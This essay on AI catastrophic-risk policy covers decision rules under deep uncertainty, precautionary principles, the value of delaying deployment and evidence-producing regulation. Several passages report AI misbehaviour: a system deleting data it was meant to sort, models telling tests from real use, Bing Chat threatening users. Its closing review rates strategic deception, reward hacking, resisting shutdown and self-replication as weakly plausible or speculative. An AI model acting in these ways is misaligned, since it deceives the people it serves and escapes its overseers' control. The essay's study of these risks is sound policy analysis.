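Most published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are far higher than the probability in Pascal's mugging. Even the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, nearly 40 trillion times Pascal's estimate of 1 in 10 quadrillion for the mugger. A sceptic who thinks the risk from AI is as low as Pascal's estimate can fairly call the argument a mugging, but the disagreement is then about how large the risk is, not about how to treat tiny probabilities.

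The chance that one person's work will prevent a catastrophe may well be tiny. Suppose that the risk is 1% and that 100,000 people working together could reduce it to 0.5%. The average contribution per person is a reduction of 1 in 20 million. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, that still prevents 400 expected deaths, without counting anyone in future generations:

0.005 ÷ 100,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 400

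The *Pascal's mugging* entry compares this kind of work to voting. A single vote almost never decides a national election, but voting isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, because the votes together determine who wins. If each of the 100,000 people ignored any probability below one in a million, none of them would do anything, and the risk would stay at 1%. It makes more sense to apply such a limit to their combined effect. Governments rarely have this problem because they act on a larger scale. A law that lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9% would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

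The comparison with voting is too favourable in one respect, because we know that votes add up and which candidate each vote helps, but nobody has shown that 100,000 people could halve the risk from AI. Some of their work might even increase it, for instance by making a dangerous system seem safe enough to release. If a project is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero. Including 10¹⁶ future people in the calculation doesn't change this, because it multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible good.

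It therefore helps to check whether an effort would still be worthwhile if only people now alive counted. If the risk is 1%, Shulman and Thornley's figures imply that a $10 billion American programme could be worthwhile on this basis even if it removed only a small part of the risk. But if the risk were one in a billion, removing all of it would save only eight expected lives among people now alive. Anyone who still wanted to spend $10 billion would have to justify it by counting the lives of future generations, and would then need to answer both Thorstad and the mugger.

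## How should a government decide when it cannot assign a probability?

Decision theorists use "risk" only for situations in which people know the possible outcomes and can give each one a probability, as in roulette. Under deep uncertainty, people know the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds a harder case, ignorance, in which people cannot list all the possible outcomes.

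Advanced AI involves some of each. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, contrast it with a new drug. Doctors may not know how often the drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to look for it. Many of the harms AI might cause have never happened, and nobody has thought of them yet.

Some cases fall between risk and deep uncertainty because people can give a range for a probability but nothing more exact. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, calls this "bounded" uncertainty. A range is sometimes enough to decide. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it even without a more exact estimate. The same reasoning can apply to AI. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $10 billion programme would pay for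 itself by removing about a sixtieth of a 0.1% risk, or a smaller share of any larger risk. An official who is confident that the risk is at least 0.1%, and that the programme would remove that much of it, needs no better estimate. A range is harder to use when it is so wide that one end supports a policy and the other end counts against it.

### Can anyone avoid using probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson replies that uncertainty about the odds does not justify inaction. He imagines government scientists who report that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians but cannot say how likely this is. Few people would want the government to wait for an exact probability. Governments have already acted on rough estimates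 about climate change, pandemics and genetically modified crops, although Tokson concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

Tokson also thinks the estimates have a better basis than the critics think, because each step towards extinction has some precedent. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. AI systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. These examples make each step easier to believe, but we can't tell from them whether its probability is 2% or 50%. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts gave extinction or something equivalent at least a 10% chance. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer reached 10% for only one of the three versions of the question.

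*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) goes further and denies that policymakers ever face deep uncertainty. This working paper for the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, follows the economist Milton Friedman, who held that people act as if they assigned a probability to every event. Someone who takes the New York subway to work tomorrow must think a terrorist attack on it that day is unlikely, even if they claim that nobody can put a number on the risk.

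A related argument is meant to show that refusing to use probabilities is irrational. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Congress passes an AI law this year, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. They have spent $1.20 and will get back $1 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and people can avoid one by keeping their betting prices consistent with the rules of probability.

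But consistency doesn't require a single number. A cautious person could buy the first ticket for 20 cents or less, sell it for 60 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Nobody could exploit them. Experiments also cast doubt on Friedman's claim. Farber (2022) describes one in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* with two urns of red and blue balls. One urn is half red and half blue, and the other has an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whether they are betting on red or on blue. No single probability for the other urn can explain both choices, because red and blue would each have to be less than 50% likely.

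Sunstein adds that a probability inferred from someone's behaviour may not be worth acting on. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could be made to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would base a decision on it. Phillips-Robins replies that officials cannot avoid making some estimate, so they should try to improve it.

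Governments can do without exact probabilities, but they can't avoid judging whether a danger is large enough to justify a particular measure. A decision usually reveals only whether an estimate is above or below a threshold. An official who refuses to spend $10 billion on AI safety presumably thinks the money would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than about 1 in 65,000, but the official's estimate could be one in a million or zero.

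### A worked example

Suppose a government must choose between adopting no new rules, requiring safety tests, and pausing the development of frontier models. It doesn't know whether advanced AI is safe, dangerous in ways that tests would fully reveal, or dangerous in ways that they would only partly reveal. The table gives each outcome an invented value, where 0 means no change from today.

| Policy | AI is safe | Tests reveal all the danger | Tests reveal part of the danger |
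|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | −50 | −200 |
| Safety tests | 80 | 60 | −80 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An optimist might give the three columns probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. The expected value of having no new rules is then:

0.95 × 100 − 0.04 × 50 − 0.01 × 200 = 91

A pessimist might choose 60%, 30% and 10%, which lowers the expected value to 25.

Two other methods use no probabilities. Under maximin, the government chooses the policy whose worst result is best. Under minimax regret, it compares each policy's result with the best result available in the same circumstances, and the shortfall is the regret. If AI is safe, for example, a pause produces 0 and having no new rules produces 100, so the pause has a regret of 100. The government then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

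| Method | No new rules | Safety tests | Pause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, optimist | 91 | 77.6 | 0 | No new rules |
| Expected value, pessimist | 25 | 58 | 0 | Safety tests |
| Maximin (worst result) | −200 | −80 | 0 | Pause |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 200 | 80 | 100 | Safety tests |

The optimist and the pessimist agree about every value in the first table but choose different policies. Neither would choose a pause, which has the highest expected value only if the chance of a danger that tests partly miss is above about 43%. Maximin leads to a pause however unlikely that danger is, even if safe AI were worth a million instead of 100.

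Minimax regret gives some weight to missed benefits, but the option it favors depends on the size of the losses. If the worst result of safety tests were −120 instead of −80, a pause would have the smallest maximum regret. People who put human extinction in the last column will therefore usually get the same answer from both methods, provided a pause would prevent extinction.

It might not, because companies in other countries could carry on. If the last column is −200 for all three policies, their worst results are equal, so maximin gives no reason to prefer any of them. Minimax regret still favours safety tests. Phillips-Robins thinks real decisions are usually like this. For instance, no policy can completely rule out a terrible pandemic, so an official who looks for one that does won't find it.

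Farber recommends a compromise that economists call α-maxmin. The official picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express pessimism, and scores each policy as

α × worst result + (1 − α) × best result

In the original example, the official should adopt no new rules if α is below one seventh, require tests if it is between one seventh and one half, and order a pause if it is higher. Farber likes this method because politicians and voters can understand α and argue about it, whereas experts might otherwise hide the same value judgement in a technical model. But the method ignores every result between the best and the worst, and an official can't use decision theory to work out which α to choose.

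### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

Maximin can lead to absurd choices. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of harming millions in a way the trials missed. A regulator who followed maximin would reject it. A government that spent all it could on removing one catastrophic danger might also have nothing left for others, including far more likely ones.

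The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would therefore limit maximin to cases where there are no reliable probabilities, the other options could end in an unacceptable disaster, the threat is realistic, and people care relatively little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum. For AI, extinction is clearly unacceptable, and many people think reliable probabilities are missing. People disagree about whether the threat is realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, since AI's supporters expect it to cure diseases and make people much richer.

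Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits maximin, and describes SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements, as a small step in the right direction. But in the worked example, maximin leads to a pause, which is much stricter than those requirements. A government that wants moderate rules needs a different argument for them, such as the pessimist's expected value or minimax regret. Gardiner's conditions do, however, fit a measure better when people give up little by adopting it.

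Past uses of maximin also give reason for caution. Gardiner applied his version to genetically modified crops, and Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

### The precautionary principle

Many treaties and laws include a precautionary principle, but its versions differ greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version. It holds that when there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. It does not specify how much protection governments should provide. Tokson's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor essentially applies this weak version to AI.

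A group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and says that those who want to carry out the activity must bear the burden of proof. As the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* notes, this version also covers harms that are neither serious nor irreversible. Applied to AI, it would require a company to show that a model was safe before building or releasing it.

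Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle leads "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so the principle rules out all of them. He thinks it seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. A death caused by an AI system has an identifiable victim whose family can complain, whereas nobody can identify the person who would have lived if a medicine had arrived a year earlier.

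A case in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how hard it can be to tell which option is the cautious one. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether it will recover on its own, die regardless, or survive only if iron acetate is added. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's side effects on animals count as −5. The worst outcome is −17 if the lake is treated and −12 if it is left alone, so maximin, which compares worst outcomes, favours leaving it alone. But treating the lake could turn out at most 5 worse than leaving it alone, while leaving it alone could turn out as much as 7 worse than treating it, so minimax regret favours treatment. Philosophers and economists have defended each of these choices as the precautionary one.

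Sachs (2011) argues in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong version of the principle puts the burden of proof on firms, which have to research the dangers of their products. Read this way, it need not paralyse anyone, since drug companies already have to provide evidence of safety before selling a medicine. But a regulator still has to decide how much evidence is enough and consider what patients lose while they wait. The burden would be heavier for AI companies, because if nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligence would be safe, requiring proof amounts to a ban.

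### A narrower principle for catastrophes

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which applies precaution only to the worst dangers. He gave three reasons for it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006): people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, politicians tend to delay when the costs of prevention are immediate and the benefits come much later, and some dangers involve deep uncertainty, which ordinary methods handle badly.

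Farber distinguishes several versions of this principle, from weak to strong. The weakest only requires regulators to take account of catastrophes even if they are very unlikely. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, like an insurance policy, and the size of the margin depends on its cost. The strongest version, which Sunstein thinks makes sense only sometimes, requires the government to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

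The principle avoids the paralysis objection only if the catastrophic dangers are mostly on one side. With AI, there may be serious losses on both. If advanced AI would lead to medicines that prevented 1% of the world's 62 million yearly deaths, delaying it by a year would cost about 620,000 lives. To save as many lives among the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by

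620,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000775

or about 1 in 13,000.

A principle that applies only to catastrophes could leave out deaths caused by a delay, because they would happen one at a time, in hospitals all over the world. There would be more than 6 million such deaths in ten years. AEI, an American think tank, therefore recommends comparing the worst case of releasing an AI application with the worst case of not releasing it, including the benefits that people would lose.

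This comparison doesn't rule out precaution. A year's delay could easily lower the risk by more than 1 in 13,000 if it allowed researchers to fix a serious flaw, but it might not lower the risk at all if companies spent the year building larger models in secret. The government has to judge what people would do with the extra time, which matters more than the exact size of the total risk.

Sunstein's 2024 article, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, sets similar limits. It argues that trying to eliminate the worst case is a mistake if doing so would be very costly or risky, destroy large benefits or create uncertain dangers of its own. A long worldwide pause in AI development could do all of this, while a month of testing probably would not. Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable where a catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent,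 even if the measures later prove excessive.

### Adding reasons to the numbers

American agencies that compare the costs and benefits of a proposed rule follow a White House document called Circular A-4. The 2003 version advises them to describe several plausible scenarios if they cannot estimate how likely each one is, and to consider doing more research. Farber criticizes it for not explaining how to construct the scenarios or how to use them. The White House budget office updated the document in 2023 but brought back the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

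In 2022, Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment under which agencies would still begin with a numerical benefit-cost analysis. If the result depended on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, they would also have to defend the policy in words. An official who wanted $10 billion for AI safety, for example, would need to explain which failures the money would prevent, and how. Phillips-Robins also wanted agencies to send the White House a yearly report on the catastrophic risks in their field.

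The written case is meant to catch mistakes in the calculation. A local clean-up programme could plausibly save ten lives, but if an analysis shows that a programme will save billions, the most likely explanation may be an error in the analysis. Phillips-Robins points out that in some statistical models, a larger claimed benefit can even lower the expected value of a policy, because the claim's credibility falls faster than the benefit grows.

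No trial has shown that agencies make better decisions when they have to explain them in writing. Written explanations can also mislead, because people often find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes the story less probable. An agency could therefore use a vivid account of an AI disaster to make a poor estimate look convincing. Outsiders could at least check the steps in that account, as they can with Carlsmith's premises.

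### Planning for many futures

A government can also look for a policy that works tolerably well in many possible futures, instead of the best policy for the most likely one. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a version of this approach called Robust Decision Making. They use a computer model to test each policy against hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it and test it again. Planners have used related methods for American defence and Dutch flood protection. These methods are hard to apply to AI because nobody has a trustworthy model of how a given law would change the danger.

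*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the need for a probability by asking what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. If an AI system copied itself to rented computers, for example, someone would have to detect it and have the legal power to shut those computers down. Officials can work out who that would be without knowing how likely the event is.

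Britain's experience with Covid-19 shows why it is risky to plan for a single future. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government did not prepare for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Planning for several scenarios can also go wrong if they are poorly chosen. Of the 15 national emergency scenarios the American government drew up, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed its list of the capabilities it needed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose scenarios that differ in specified ways, such as whether anyone intended the harm. Their 28 scenarios cover loss of control, the concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks.

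In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against these scenarios. They judged whether each capability would help, whether the government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and how much harm its use might do. Most decision rules produced similar rankings. The ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries were near the top. If that result holds, a government could start preparing these capabilities before deciding how cautious to be.

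One rule, which counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, gave a very different ranking. Containing a deployed AI system came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in just 4%. The researchers also found that the government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in time, and that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once.

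Mengesha and colleagues stress that these findings are tentative. The research team made the ratings itself, and each capability has at most two. Treating all scenarios equally also doesn't entirely remove probability from the analysis. If half of the scenarios involve cyberattacks, the ranking will favour capabilities that help against them, just as if the team had judged cyberattacks to be more likely. The pilot shows that a small team can carry out the exercise, but not that a government following the resulting advice would cope better in a crisis. It also covers only how to respond to a disaster, not whether companies should build the systems that might cause one.

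### Inventing catastrophes and pricing them

Planners can only prepare for events that someone has imagined. *Dark Speculation* proposes a way to imagine more of them. Carpenter and colleagues would have one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission the next story.

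The model for this is an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specifies the wind speed and direction, so insurers can work out which customers would be affected.

Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ, the expected loss is λξ a year. An analyst who does not write scenarios might still think of a share π of these dangers, and would underestimate the expected loss by

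(1 − π) × λξ

If a certain kind of AI disaster happened once in 1,000 years and cost $500 billion, the expected loss would be $500 million a year. If π is one fifth, the analyst misses $400 million of that.

This result follows almost directly from assuming that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. If they exaggerate every danger, writing more stories will make the total less accurate. Adding up overlapping stories would also count the same danger twice. Carpenter and colleagues hope that separating the underwriters from the story writers will help, because underwriters who did not write a frightening story may be more willing to call it improbable. They present no trial of this, and suggest that the best way to learn whether the method is useful is to try it.

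The terrorism exercise is also a weaker precedent than it first appears. The government mainly asks insurers how much an attack would cost, which they can estimate from the value of buildings and the number of workers nearby. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask underwriters how likely an AI catastrophe is, but underwriters have no past cases to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to other forecasts could also apply to the underwriters' answers.

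The stories could reveal useful precautions even without reliable probabilities. In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. A government could respond by monitoring requests for such designs and checking laboratories for the ingredients, whatever the odds of the attack. But publishing the stories might give terrorists ideas, and an AI system with harmful goals might avoid the methods that people had prepared for.

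Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who write many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the dangers they have missed. A list of 500 imagined catastrophes would still need the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick recommended for nuclear accidents, and a government could not work out the probability of that category from the 500 entries.

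## Why not wait for stronger evidence before regulating?

A government that distrusts every forecast of an AI catastrophe could delay new rules until it knows more. It would then face the evidence dilemma, the choice between entrenching bad rules and leaving people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to AI systems gaining abilities faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about their effects. Their report does not try to resolve the dilemma or recommend policies.

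Stronger evidence is slow to arrive partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep what they know private. Tests before release also don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. In 2025, several developers had no proof that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, but they added safeguards because they could not rule it out.

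Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the potential harm is severe. The paper therefore proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until more is known about the AI abilities they depend on.

### What a delay is worth

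Suppose that a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. If it is dangerous, deploying it causes a loss of 200 that nobody can reverse. A government can allow it now, or wait one period, give up the first 10, and find out which kind of technology it is. If the chance of danger is 5%, the expected values are:

Deploy now: 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9

Wait and find out: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

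Waiting is slightly better, because the government can still decide not to deploy after learning the truth. If the delay reveals nothing, the government faces the same 5% risk with only one period of benefits left. Deploying then has an expected value of −0.5, so the best choice is never to deploy, which has a value of 0. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if somebody learns something from it or uses the time to make the technology safer.

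| Chance of danger | Deploy now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 8% | 2.4 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 15% | −13 | 8.5 | 0 |

Deploying now and waiting to learn whether the technology is dangerous are equally good when the chance of danger is 10/210, or about 4.8%. Deploying now is better than never deploying if the chance is below 20/220, or about 9.1%. Between those two figures, the technology would pass a simple cost-benefit test, but waiting would be better still. Option value is the economists' term for the advantage of keeping a choice open until more is known.

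At a risk of 1%, delaying AI by one period is the better choice only if the loss from a catastrophe is more than 99 times the benefit given up by waiting. The loss from extinction could easily be that large. On Jones's figures, a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If AI's benefits each year were worth a tenth of a year's consumption, a person would lose 1,800 times as much by dying as by waiting a year, so a year's delay would make sense at any risk above about 1 in 1,800. But this assumes that we would learn for certain during that year whether the technology was dangerous.

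No real delay would expose every danger. Suppose a delay exposes only some of them, and the government deploys the technology if it finds nothing wrong. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the delay is better than deploying now only if it exposes more than 95% of the dangers. If the risk is 8%, exposing 58% is enough.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and an industry that has switched may then be unable to go back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but every year without one makes it less likely.

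In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever occur is 20%. If it is going to occur, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability after *t* quiet years is

0.2e^(−t/20) ÷ (0.2e^(−t/20) + 0.8)

which gives 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. An industry should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the industries that had switched would be stuck after a disaster, so at the start, an industry that switches has a 0.5% chance per year of being trapped by one:

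0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005

In the model, the industries with the least potential for harm should adopt the new technology first. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, it should take almost 60, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less.

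Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a tax that differs between industries or, where that is impractical, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. Their analysis also covers only the use of a finished technology, a limitation that matters especially for catastrophic risk. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not help if an AI system did its damage while its developer was still testing it.

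The case for delay also depends on the assumption that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms show up only in use. Suppose that AI yields 10 per period and, if harmful, also does damage of 50 per period, and that a government can withdraw it after the first. With a 30% chance of harm, the first period has an expected value of −5:

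10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5

But the government then knows whether AI is harmful. There is a 70% chance that adoption can continue safely and gain another 10. That expected gain of 7 outweighs the early loss, leaving a total of +2. If adoption is irreversible, there is again reason for caution, and Gans finds that the best course may be partial adoption, wide enough to reveal problems but narrow enough to limit them.

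Gans is mainly concerned with misinformation, lost jobs and cybersecurity. A country can learn from its mistakes with harms like these, but for the worst risks the knowledge has to come from laboratories, limited trials or smaller accidents. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a regulator first decide whether a system may go straight to the public or must undergo a restricted trial, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know how learning will happen and depends on developers who have little reason to share their real beliefs. The safest policy in that model is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a strict limit on experiments.

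### The case for holding back

Laws can be hard to reverse too. A company that has paid to comply with a licensing rule may want to keep it because it burdens new competitors, and people are unlikely to notice the research that a law prevented. Regulating on poor information can therefore make it harder to choose a different policy later. Extinction would be a worse loss because it is permanent, while a bad law can be repealed. But anyone who thinks the catastrophe very improbable and a bad law very likely could reasonably prefer to wait.

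California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used some of these arguments when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large models, and companies that provided the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the public might therefore feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

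Newsom wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts for a scientific analysis of where frontier models were heading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the veto hard to reconcile with these statements. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he describes the bill's main effect as making anyone who spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow a safety plan of their own choosing. If that is right, Newsom demanded a lot of evidence for a fairly modest rule. His objection to the size threshold is stronger, because it would apply even if the evidence of danger were strong.

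Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case against drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies instead of treating it as a humanlike being. In his slides, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", which would leave time to notice problems and respond. He and Kapoor call this the median outcome, not a certainty. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to rely on resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from shocks, as the main defence against catastrophe. In their view, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

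Resilience doesn't depend on a correct forecast. Stronger computer security in hospitals and power stations is useful whether the attacker is a criminal, a hostile state or an escaped AI system. The argument is also compatible with laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes, according to a review in the legal journal Jotwell.

The main question is whether slow change in the past implies slow change in the future. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about policy, because a country facing an abnormal technology needs strong defences even more. Resilience can stop a small disaster from growing into a large one, but there is no recovery from extinction. People who consider extinction a serious possibility will therefore also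 want measures that make the first failure less likely.

### Rules that produce evidence

A government that lacks the evidence to decide whether to restrict AI can require companies to produce it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a poor reason to postpone process rules that would supply it.

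A February 2025 paper lists 15 measures that would generate evidence about AI risks. A government could require developers to register frontier models, assess their risks, let outsiders check the assessment, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. It could also protect employees who report violations. By the paper's count, the European Union had nine measures fully in place and five in part. The United States had one, a government institute for AI safety, and its future was in doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have all since begun to adopt measures of this kind.

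Casper and colleagues also doubt that the existing evidence is unbiased. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users, but the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than those that are not, and AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers who study their products. Lawyers even advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since a court might later see the document. If the law required such records, companies could no longer protect themselves by leaving dangers undocumented.

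Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to call for more research in order to delay regulation. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it does not make the request wrong. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, partly because five of the 17 had business ties that the article did not disclose. But the two groups' positions overlap. Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence for "highly committal" policies, and they also call for registration, testing and incident reports. The groups disagree mostly about whether governments should make such measures compulsory now.

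The worked example shows why cheap information can be so valuable. Suppose that, instead of a delay that costs 10, the government requires a quick test that costs 1. At a 5% risk, a test that exposes only half of all dangers raises the expected value from 9 to 13:

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 − 1 = 13

On those terms, any test that catches more than a tenth of dangers is worth having, whereas a full period's delay was worthwhile only if it caught more than 95%. These figures hold only if someone acts on a bad result. A registration form or incident report cannot itself stop a dangerous model, and a company could treat a weak test as proof of safety.

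Critics of process rules worry that they will burden companies and lead to overreach later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They add that if the information these rules produce leads to stricter laws, it will be because people found it persuasive. The reply about burden is less convincing when applied to small developers, who would need to hire staff to do what large companies already do. Limiting the rules to the most expensive models solves that problem but brings back Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous too.

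### The evidence on loss of control

By October 2026, researchers had published many experiments on whether AI systems might escape human control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to this. They asked whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it, and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the researchers rated every study separately and settled differences by majority vote.

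A study that failed badly on any of the three questions counted as "speculative". A study with mostly moderate weaknesses could make a property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what it found. Only a mostly sound study could make a property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

| Property | Meaning | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and pursuing goals without help | Weakly plausible |
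| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to achieve something | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way training scores success | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Learning a goal that fits the training but not the real task | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible |
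| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster, so "weakly plausible" can't be converted into 1% or 10%. The evidence on deception is the broadest, with seven assessments, but it is unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or following patterns set up by artificial prompts. Only two studies examined replication, and they pointed in opposite directions.

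The verdict on situational awareness is the least robust. More generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible", and stricter scoring to "highly implausible". It also seems to conflict with Bengio and colleagues' finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. One possible reason is that tests of self-knowledge cannot easily separate awareness from memorised facts about AI. Another is that Uuk and colleagues assessed only models released up to mid-2025.

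The studies reviewed were chosen partly for their influence, so dramatic results are probably overrepresented, and the evidence was still weak. Sceptics can fairly cite this, but the weakness lies mostly in the experiments, not in results showing that the models were harmless. No study gave strong evidence that its findings would hold in the real world, and for the most dangerous abilities perhaps none can, because a responsible scientist can't release a model onto the internet to see whether anyone can stop it. A government that insisted on such proof before acting would be waiting for evidence that no ethical experiment could provide.

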